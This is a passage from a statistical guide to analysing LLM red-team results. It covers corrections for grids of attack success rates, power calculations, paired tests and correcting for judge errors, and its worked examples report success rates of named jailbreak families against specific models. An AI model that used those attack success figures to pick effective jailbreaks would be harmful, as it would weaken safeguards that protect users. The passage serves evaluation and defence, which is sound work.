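| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
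| 6 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Findings | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The choice of correction can decide whether any finding remains significant. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants anticipate users' needs, tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores. Six of these compared its "recovery" score with existing benchmarks. Three of the six were significant both without correction and with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none were significant with the Holm correction.

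Correcting for multiple comparisons widens the intervals. For 95% confidence that all 80 intervals contain their true rates, the Bonferroni correction sets the error probability of each interval to 0.05/80. For a cell with 0 successes on 50 goals, the two-sided upper limit p is then the solution to (1 − p)^50 = 0.025/80, which is 14.9%, compared with 7.1% before correction. Lowering the corrected limit to 7.1% would take 110 goals per cell, again with 0 successes. The limit grows slowly with the size of the grid, reaching 18.7% for 800 cells with 50 goals each.

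A team can reduce the multiple-comparisons problem by testing fewer pairs. If it only wants to compare the eight models' average rates across the ten attacks, it has 28 pairs to test instead of the 3,160 pairs among all 80 cells.

### Cells that share goals

Red teams usually use the same goals in every cell, so the cells' errors are correlated. If the list happens to contain unusually easy goals, most of the rates will be too high. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but its intervals are wider than necessary because correlated errors make it less likely that at least one interval misses its true rate.

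The *max-t* method estimates how much correction the correlation requires:

1. Draw 50 goals at random from the original 50, with replacement, and keep all 80 results for each goal drawn.
2. For each cell, calculate how many standard errors the new rate is from the original rate.
3. Record the largest of these 80 distances.
4. Repeat thousands of times and find the value c that 95% of the recorded distances do not exceed.
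5. Give every cell an interval of its rate plus or minus c standard errors.

If the errors are normally distributed, c is 3.41 for 80 independent cells and 1.96 for 80 perfectly correlated ones. It is about 3.25 when every pair of cells has a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.9 when the correlation is 0.8. The intervals are therefore much narrower than Bonferroni intervals only when the cells are strongly correlated.

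*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a similar method for grids of AI systems and tuning budgets. It gives each test item the same random weight across the whole grid, which preserves the correlation between cells. It bases the width of all the intervals on the largest error in the grid.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, max-t fails for a cell with no successes. The distance in step 2 is undefined, and the interval has zero width whatever the value of c. A grid from a well-defended model may contain many such cells.

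### Simulated error rates with few goals

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared these corrections in simulations for evalstats, a free Python package for analysing AI evaluations. Each artificial dataset contained 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, tested on the same set of 15 to 1,000 items. For yes-or-no results, pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, with extra scenarios in which one condition won nearly all the disagreements. The correlation between conditions ranged from almost zero to 0.95.

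The simulations used scenarios without real differences to measure the family-wise error rate over all pairwise comparisons, and scenarios with small to moderate differences to measure power, defined here as the chance of finding the truly best condition significantly different from all the others. Each setting had 500 simulated datasets. The table gives the results for yes-or-no data.

| Method | Error rate, 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Power, average over all sizes |
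|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| Max-t | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 21.9% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 22.8% |
| Westfall-Young | 1.8% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 22.9% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the logical relationships between comparisons. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so fewer of the remaining comparisons can be false findings. Romano-Wolf is a stepwise version of max-t, and Westfall-Young shuffles results between conditions.

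The first three methods had error rates far below the permitted 5%, especially with few items. Their power was nearly the same, so the choice among them matters little. Benjamini-Hochberg had the most power, but its low error rates come from scenarios with no real differences, where it also limits the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, it can produce more false findings.

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. If any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Shaffer is better for every comparison, because Romano-Wolf's error rate can then be too high. With 50 goals, this exception covers any cell with a success rate below 10%, so it will apply to many red-team grids.

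Max-t also performed badly for intervals around the differences between conditions. On yes-or-no data with real differences, only 86% of its sets of 95% intervals contained all the true differences, and in the worst setting 3% did. The Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni, achieved 98% on average and 93% at worst. The largest simulated family had 190 comparisons, far fewer than the 3,160 in the 80-cell grid.

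### Partial pooling

Instead of testing each cell more strictly, a team can use partial pooling, as in the hierarchical models for repeated attempts, to move each cell's rate towards the grid's average. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses the idea to estimate the reliability of AI agents' skills, gives the formula for one cell with S successes in n attempts:

pooled estimate = (α + S) / (α + β + n)

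The parameters α and β describe a beta distribution of true rates across cells, and a team can estimate them from the whole grid. If α is 2 and β is 18, the average rate is 10%, and pooling has the same effect as adding 20 goals to each cell, 2 of them successful. A cell with 10 successes in 50 goals then has a pooled estimate of 17.1% instead of 20%, and a cell with no successes in 50 goals has 2.9% instead of zero.

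In the grid with no real differences, the observed rates vary about as much as they would from chance alone, so the fitted distribution will usually be very narrow. Every pooled estimate will then be close to 10%, and no cell will stand out. For this reason, some statisticians regard partial pooling as an alternative to correction, but it does not guarantee any particular family-wise error rate.

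The simple formula assumes that the cells are *exchangeable*, meaning that before the test nobody has a reason to expect a higher rate in one cell than in another. Red teams usually have such reasons because some attacks are known to be strong and some models are known to be well defended. A better statistical model includes a separate effect for each attack and each tested model, and for each goal if the cells share goals. With only eight tested models, the estimate of how much they vary will be very imprecise.

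Pooling reduces the typical error but adds some bias, which is greatest for unusual cells. With α = 2 and β = 18, the typical error for a cell with a true rate of 10% falls from 4.2 percentage points to 3.0. For a cell with a true rate of 40%, it rises from 6.9 points to 9.9, because the pooled estimate averages only 31%. If one attack is exceptionally effective against one model, pooling can hide the weakness the red team was looking for, so the unpooled counts should appear alongside the pooled estimates.

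*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that pooling is particularly useful when sample sizes are uneven. Researchers can check whether pooling suits their data by comparing models with and without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, compared the two across five tasks and used the pooled model because it predicted left-out results better.

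Pooling results across tasks can't make up for having too few goals. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to the success rates of different tasks and uses it to predict 60-trial results from five trials. On one dataset with 30 tasks, the average error fell from 12.9 percentage points to 4.8. The 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, because 30 tasks are a small sample.

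### A published grid with 60 goals per cell

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested three attacks on four open models, with 60 goals from JailbreakBench in each of the 12 cells. Success rates ranged from 5.0% to 80.0%. They also studied how a model's word probabilities change while it writes its answer, and argued that attacks with nearly identical success rates can work in different ways.

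Their main results table gives the rates without intervals, although they calculate bootstrap intervals for their own measure and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its 12 tests. Readers can work out the counts from the percentages and use them to calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals. For example, the 5.0% and 8.3% for two of the attacks on Llama are three and five successes.

| Model and attack | Successes out of 60 | Rate | 95% interval, this cell alone | 95% interval, corrected for 12 cells |
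|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, multi-turn manipulation | 3 | 5.0% | 1.0% to 13.9% | 0.4% to 18.7% |
| Llama, optimised suffix | 5 | 8.3% | 2.8% to 18.4% | 1.5% to 23.6% |
| Qwen, optimised suffix | 46 | 76.7% | 64.0% to 86.6% | 58.1% to 90.0% |
| Mistral, nested fiction | 48 | 80.0% | 67.7% to 89.2% | 61.9% to 92.2% |

The large differences in the grid remain after correction. Seven of the other 11 cells have corrected upper limits below 61.9%, the lower limit of the highest cell. But the highest cell is only two goals above the next, so the grid doesn't show which combination is the most vulnerable.

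Apparent similarities between cells are uncertain too. One of the paper's main examples compares the same attack on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%). Treating the two samples as independent gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the difference, so the true rates for the wider population of goals could be far apart. This uncertainty matters less for conclusions about only the 60 listed goals, because Park and colleagues turned off random sampling when the models answered.

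Partial pooling would hardly change this grid, because the cells' underlying rates really differ. Using a beta distribution fitted to the 12 rates has the same effect as adding only about 2.5 goals to each cell, so it moves the 80.0% rate to 78.4% and the 5.0% rate to 6.4%.

### Missing cells and attack-specific weaknesses

Some grids have missing cells, often because a team couldn't run every attack on every model. *False Floors* examines a 5-by-6 grid with 9 of its 30 cells missing and concludes that the data do not identify the effect of the attacks. If one attack faced mostly weak models and another mostly strong ones, the first will have a higher average even if the two are equally effective. Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot remove this bias. The highest of the 21 observed cells may also not be the highest in the full grid.

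People often use grids to argue that particular models are weak against particular attacks, for example because model A beats model B on one attack and loses to it on another. Bhatti and Vaddina show that such reversals are weak evidence. They simulated 16 attacks with 139 attempts per cell, giving all the models the same true rate on each attack. The order of the two models still changed on at least one attack in 99.2% of pairs, compared with only 43.8% in the real data.

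A better test is whether a cell differs from what its row and column predict. Bhatti and Vaddina fitted a model in which each attack and each language model had its own effect but their combinations had no extra effect, then simulated new grids from it. In a grid of HarmBench results, extra effects accounted for 18.5% of the variation, compared with about 6.5% in the simulations, so many of them were probably real. In a grid of results from SORRY-Bench, another safety benchmark, they accounted for 20.3%, but chance explained 84% of that.

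Using the wrong comparison can produce more false findings than multiple testing does. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studied bias against people with particular pairs of identities, such as a religion and a gender. Audits usually flag a pair if the model treats people with both identities worse than people with either one alone, but this also happens when two separate biases add up. In 150 artificial datasets where no pair had any bias beyond that sum, this rule flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs. A test based on the sum, with family-wise error control, flagged an average of 0.09.

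### When a grid needs no correction

A grid that only describes results may not need correction for multiple comparisons. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a study of jailbreak defences, leaves a 30-cell table uncorrected because its bold type is only descriptive. The paper names a separate test for each claim that goes beyond description.

Correction can also be harmful when a team uses a grid to screen for weaknesses. A false alarm leads to one retest, but a stricter threshold may cause the team to overlook a real weakness. If the team retests every suspicious cell on new goals, it can use a loose threshold in the first round and correct only for the number of cells retested in the second.

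*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of AI guardrails, argues against a single correction for all 54 of its comparisons because they answer different questions. It divides them into four families fixed in advance and applies the Holm correction within each, which leaves 24 comparisons significant. This approach is reasonable, but it controls the error rate only within each family. With four independent families, the chance of at least one false finding across the study can be as high as 18.5%. If the researchers had chosen the families after seeing the results, they could have grouped the comparisons to keep their preferred findings significant.

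These arguments no longer apply once the text calls one model "most vulnerable" to one attack. That claim infers something about true rates from a cell chosen for its result, even if the table was only meant to describe the observed results. Joint resampling can show how secure such a claim is. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues found that each of the two tied leaders came first in only about 30% of resamples, while the third-placed model came first in 26%.

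Claims about safety also depend on how the team chose the cells. If a team picks out the clean cells from a mixed grid and reports upper limits for them, it needs to use the corrected limit of 14.9%. But a rule that approves a model only if every cell is clean needs no correction. If any cell's true rate were above the one-sided limit of 5.8%, that cell would have less than a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of every cell being clean could be no higher.

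## Reanalysed comparisons: what differences a small goal set can detect

The claim that one model is safer than another depends on the difference between two success rates, both of which have sampling error. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) checked OpenAI's claim that its reasoning model o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones.

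### o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public lists of requests that OpenAI had used. A model should refuse the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and answer the 250 in XSTest, which are harmless although many look harmful. The p-values are theirs, and the intervals are calculated from their counts.

| List | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
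|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 points (2.8 to 14.4) | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4.0 points (−1.1 to 9.1) | 0.12 |

The public data are good evidence that o1 refused more harmful requests, but they do not establish that it also refused fewer harmless ones. A claim that it improved on both needs both results to be significant. One lucky result cannot support that claim, so it needs no correction for multiple tests, but it is harder to prove. If both improvements are real, and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting its own, both tests will succeed only 64% of the time.

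Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels in one of OpenAI's figures, so the counts may be slightly wrong. An error of one request in each XSTest count would not make that result significant. They also accept OpenAI's overall finding, because the company had tested the models on larger internal datasets as well. Their criticism is that the public lists alone could not have supported it. (Replacing the automatic judge's verdicts with human labels also removes the significance of the StrongREJECT result, but that is a measurement problem and not a sampling one.)

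The z-tests treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same requests. On XSTest, o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. This difference would be significant in a paired test if the models shared at least 13 mistakes. Depending on the overlap, the paired test's p-value could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.18. The StrongREJECT difference would be significant whatever the overlap.

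### How many goals a comparison needs

The *power* of a study is the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a red team tests two models on separate random samples of n goals, with one attempt per goal. If the true rates are p1 and p2, with average p̄, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when n is approximately:

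n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the false positive rate to 5%, and 0.84, which raises the chance of detection from about 50% to 80%.

| True success rates | Goals needed per model |
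|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

A red team with 50 goals per model would detect a difference between rates of 10% and 20% only about 29% of the time. For 80% power, the higher rate would have to be about 33%.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are few successes. *Fisher's exact test* avoids this approximation. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly between two equally vulnerable models. If attacks succeed on 0 of 50 goals against one model and 5 of 50 against the other, the p-value is 0.056, just short of significance. A z-test on the same counts gives 0.022. With 0 and 6 successes, Fisher's p-value is 0.027. If attacks succeed on 5 goals against the safer model, they must succeed on at least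 14 against the other for the difference to be significant.

With 50 goals per model, an observed difference must be at least 12 percentage points to be significant under Fisher's test. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant result will therefore exaggerate it.

Differences between rare success rates are much harder to detect. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate, using a one-sided z-test and 8,000 simulations for each list size. The power was 18.7% with 400 prompts per model (the size of HarmBench), 22.6% with 520 (AdvBench) and 59.3% with 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, or about 4,670 with a two-sided test. With the same one-sided test, 50 prompts per model would give a power of only about 1%.

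Halving a rate of 8% is far easier to detect, and four of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had enough prompts to detect it. Kaur also stresses that comparing two models is harder than setting an upper bound for one. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses, while distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about twelve times as many prompts for each model.

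### Pairing results by goal

Red teams usually test both models on the same goals, which makes a more precise comparison possible. Suppose a team makes one attempt per goal against models A and B, with these results on 50 goals:

| | Attack on B succeeds | Attack on B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on A succeeds** | 10 | 8 |
| **Attack on A fails** | 1 | 31 |

The success rate is 36% against A and 22% against B. An unpaired z-test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the 14-point difference is not significant.

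*McNemar's test* uses only the nine goals on which the models' results differ. The other 41 goals say nothing about which model is weaker. If the models have equal success rates, each of the nine is equally likely to be a success against A or against B, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance that nine tosses divide 8 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction:

p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 0.039

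The paired test is more sensitive because easy goals tend to raise both success rates and hard goals to lower both, and these shared effects cancel out in the difference. For outcomes a and b on the same goal:

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

Here the correlation between the two models' results is about 0.61. Including the covariance term reduces the standard error of the difference from 9.0 percentage points to 5.7, so the 95% interval is 3 to 25 points instead of −4 to 32.

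Pairing can also reduce the number of goals a team needs. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the team would need about 108 goals to distinguish 10% from 20% with 80% power, instead of 199 per model. If the results were uncorrelated, pairing would barely reduce that number, although the team could still use one list of about 200 goals for both models. A negative correlation would make the paired comparison less precise than an unpaired one.

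Pairing doesn't help much when successes are rare. If no attack succeeds against B, the models differ only on the goals where an attack succeeds against A. Five such goals give a McNemar p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so the team needs six successes against none to get below 0.05, as with Fisher's test. If there is one goal where an attack succeeds only against B, the team needs eight where one succeeds only against A, and if there are two, it needs ten.

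Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of pairing on ordinary capability tests. One example is HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. For typical models that answer about half of them correctly, the difference needed for significance is:

| Method | One answer per question | Average of many answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
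| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging several answers to each question helps because randomness in the answers often contributes more to the paired difference than the choice of questions does. To compare one-shot rates, a red team can likewise calculate each model's share of successful attempts on each goal, take the difference between the models, and calculate the standard error from those differences. McNemar's test would not be suitable because it needs a single yes or no for each goal and model.

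Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is often close to the standard error of one model's score. If the same were true of attacks, a red team with 50 goals and success rates near 20% could detect a difference of about 16 points with 80% power, compared with 22 points in an unpaired comparison. But all of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct. Two models from different developers may have been trained to refuse different things, which would make their results less alike.

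Pairing also requires the results for each goal. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers often select their own subsets of public lists, with as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and don't always say which prompts they chose. Readers then can't pair the results of two papers, even if both took their goals from the same list.

### Simulated comparisons

Besides simulating single models, Bowyer and colleagues tested how well different intervals work for comparing two models, again at four dataset sizes from 3 to 100 questions. For unpaired comparisons, they drew the two models' true success rates independently and uniformly between 0% and 100%. For paired comparisons, they also drew a usually positive correlation between the models' results.

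In the unpaired simulations, the textbook interval for the difference contained the true value much less often than it should in small datasets. The intervals derived from Fisher's test are for the *odds ratio*, which is one model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), divided by the other's. They were too wide, so they contained the true value more often than they should. Bayesian intervals had close to the stated coverage for both the difference and the odds ratio at all four dataset sizes.

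In the paired simulations, every non-Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues tested had much too low coverage in small datasets. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation, because it can give narrower intervals, and consider an unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable and simpler alternative. The Bayesian method's prior again matched the simulated data, so the textbook interval's failure is more informative than the Bayesian method's performance.

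The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one model has a higher success rate than the other. For 0 and 5 successes on 50 goals each, with uniform priors, there is a 98.7% probability that the second model has the higher rate. This seems more decisive than Fisher's p-value of 0.056, partly because Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues cite a proof that the test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose priors assume the most extreme difference between the models in the direction opposite to the one being tested.

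But independent uniform priors are questionable too. They make a 50-point difference quite likely before the test, which makes little sense for two versions of the same model. A prior under which related models have similar rates would require stronger evidence of a difference.

### Overlapping intervals and non-significant differences

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. In the paired example, the textbook intervals run from 23% to 49% for A and from 11% to 33% for B. They overlap considerably, but the difference is significant by McNemar's test.

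Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the comparison is unpaired. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If both rates have a margin of error of 10 points, the difference has a margin of 14 points, but the intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 20 points apart, where the p-value is below 0.6%.

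A small study will often miss a real difference between two models, so a non-significant difference is not evidence that they are equally safe. If attacks succeed on 5 of 50 goals against each model, the observed difference is zero, but its unpaired 95% interval runs from about −12 to 12 percentage points. If no attack succeeds on any of the 50 goals against either model, the results are still compatible with a difference of about 7 points in either direction.

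*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports the smallest differences its experiments could detect, so that readers can interpret the non-significant results. With 313 paired prompts, the study had 80% power to detect differences of 6 to 10 points, depending on the model. A further test with 119 prompts could detect a difference of 13 points, but the observed difference was 6, so the test can't show whether there was a real effect of that size. With 50 prompts and the same share of disagreements, the detectable difference would be about 20 points.

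To show that two models are about equally safe, a team needs an *equivalence test*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple procedure. Before the study, the team chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. It may claim equivalence only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies between minus and plus that margin. For the weaker claim of *non-inferiority*, that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, the team checks only the end of the interval least favourable to the new model.

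Claims of equivalence need many goals. If both models have a true success rate of 10% and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points, an unpaired study needs about 760 goals per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Researchers must also set the margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derives its margins from the data, so it describes them as limits on the size of an effect and does not claim equivalence.

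A difference can be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalence. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations to test whether six models became less safe inside *scaffolds*, software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. Gringras had registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points beforehand. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. In a separate comparison of question formats, a difference of 1.0 point on a factual-recall test was not significant, but Gringras did not call the formats equivalent.

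Results that are not significant individually can together be evidence of a difference. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed a study in which 25 models answered 100 school mathematics problems and new versions of them with different numbers. Many of the models had scored lower on the new versions. Fisher's test found a significant difference for only four of the 25, one of which had done better on the new versions. But when they tested seven of the models together, choosing the largest from each family, the overall decline was significant (p = 0.047). With the smallest model from each family, the p-value was 0.078, so the evidence is weak.

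### When 50 goals are enough

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small lists. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so a longer list could make the research infeasible for a university group. They argue that a small list is enough when the effect is large, and cite a study that used 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates.

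The calculations support this argument. If an existing attack succeeds on 5 of 50 goals and a new one on 45, chance is not a plausible explanation by any of these tests. Even 20 goals per attack would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 50%. Ivanova and colleagues found the same pattern in the mathematics study, where all 25 models did significantly worse when the problems included irrelevant information, even with only 100 problems.

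*0%, 45%, or 99%* compared attack success on two versions of the same 100 prompts for one of the guardrails it studied, using ten combinations of model and attack. In nine combinations, the success rate differed by 24 to 63 percentage points, and McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.00001 or less. In the tenth, no attack succeeded with either version, so there were no differing outcomes to test.

A goal set that is large enough to detect one big difference may be too small for other comparisons. Fifty goals can show that a new attack is much stronger than an old one, but not which of two strong attacks is better. If one attack succeeds on all 50 goals and the other on 45, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Similarly, a defence that reduces the success rate from 80% to 10% will almost certainly produce a significant result with 50 goals, but detecting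 a later improvement from 10% to 5% would need hundreds.

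## Tests of judges, goal lists and procedures: errors an interval leaves out

The significance tests on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an automated judge's verdicts as correct. By those verdicts, o1 refused 8.6 percentage points more of the harmful StrongREJECT requests than Claude did (p = 0.004). OpenAI also had people label the responses, and by their labels o1 refused 92% of the requests and Claude 90%. Beyer and colleagues repeated the z-test with these human-labeled rates and got a p-value of about 0.38.

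The judge understated Claude's refusal rate by 11.1 percentage points and o1's by 4.5, which accounts for most of the apparent difference between the models. The 95% interval for that difference, 2.8 to 14.4 points, excludes the 2-point difference measured with human labels. The interval for the human-labeled difference runs from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, so it doesn't prove that the models are equal.

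### How judge errors change a success rate

Write α for the true success rate. The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

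In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected success rates based on the judge's labels are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In an unpaired test, this false difference would be significant about 29% of the time with 50 goals per model and about 80% of the time with 200.

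Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 40% for the first model in the example and 75% for the second. At a true rate of 50%, the judge therefore understates the first model's rate and overstates the second's.

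### False positives near zero and over many attempts

When attacks almost never succeed, the measured rate is close to the judge's false-positive rate. In the invented example with 25 successes in 500 attempts, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would report 25 successes on average even if every attempt had failed.

False positives also make small differences harder to detect. With a perfect judge, distinguishing a 1% rate from 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected measured rates are 2.9% and 2.4%, and the test takes about 21,000 prompts per model.

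A clean result, in which the judge counts no successes, has the opposite weakness, because the judge may have missed real ones. The one-sided upper bound of 5.8% for 50 goals applies only to the rate of counted successes. Dividing it by the TPR gives a bound on the true rate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 responses and found that three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. With a TPR of 65%, the upper bound is about 9%. With a TPR of 6%, it is 97%, so the clean result gives almost no information about the true rate.

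In an any-of-k rate, each attempt adds another chance of a false positive from the judge. If these false positives are independent, they accumulate as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 1% would make 39.5% of goals look successful after 50 attempts each, even if no attempt had succeeded. A false positive rate of 0.7% would produce an apparent success rate of 50% after 100 attempts.

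### Correcting a rate with human labels

A red team that knows its judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The error rates usually have to be estimated from a sample of responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for it. Suppose the judge counts 10 successes on 50 goals, and on 100 labelled responses, half of them real successes, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The corrected rate is 12.5%, and the 95% interval by their formula runs from 0% to 30%. Wilson's interval for the uncorrected rate is 11% to 33%. Even with unlimited goals, the same 100 labels would leave an interval from 0% to 20%.

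Their formula also shows that, at low success rates, most of the added uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so a team should label more failed attempts than successful ones.

The correction works even if successes are more common among the labelled responses than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That is doubtful when a team uses error rates measured on another model or attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers agreed with the StrongREJECT judge on only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful. The responses came from five attacks on four open models. Four other judges did little better than chance on them on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. The sample left out responses that StrongREJECT had not flagged, including most of the obvious refusals, so the four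 judges would probably be more accurate in an ordinary test.

Another common correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Precision depends on the true success rate as well as on the judge. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, precision is 95% when half of the attempts succeed and 15% when 1% do. This correction also ignores successes that the judge missed.

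*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) provides data on both kinds of error. Two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, scored four million responses from a small open model, 10,000 for each of 400 AdvBench requests. Biroli labelled 500 of the responses blind. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the responses, but only 14% of its flags were correct. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

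Both judges missed many harmful responses. Of 96 labelled responses that neither had flagged, three were harmful. Scaled up to all the unflagged responses, that is about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as the judges caught between them. The true rate would then be about 3.7%, but with only three cases it could be anywhere from 2% to 9%. Granite Guardian's overall rate was therefore roughly right, even though most of its flags were wrong. Multiplying that rate by its precision would give 0.6%, which is far too low.

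Judge errors affected the any-of-k rate more. Granite Guardian counted at least one attack as successful on each of the 400 goals, but when both judges had to agree, no attack succeeded on 39 of them. On the 20 hardest goals, only 2 of the 97 labelled responses that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful.

However, false positives don't explain every gain from repeated attempts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling was still much more effective than single attempts after a correction for precision, because most successful goals had several flagged responses.

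*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that judges still make errors after researchers improve their instructions or train them on human labels, so better judges reduce the need for correction but do not remove it. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. This is sensible when the labelled sample is small, because readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the estimated error rates.

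### When judges disagree

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge, on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates throughout, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, but was much smaller for others. Because the gap varied, the choice of judge could change which model or attack ranked first.

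They had no human labels for these responses, but argue that wherever the two judges differ, at least one must disagree with human opinion. Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious, because two judges may each correctly apply a different definition of success. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 AdvBench requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. The last row of the table gives their test of repeated, unchanged requests on Llama 2-7B.

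| Test | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first under the refusal check and last under the model judge. Many of the responses contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of the 50 responses examined for one model. The refusal check wrongly counted these as successful attacks. The classifier was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the model judge, so no single adjustment would make their results agree.

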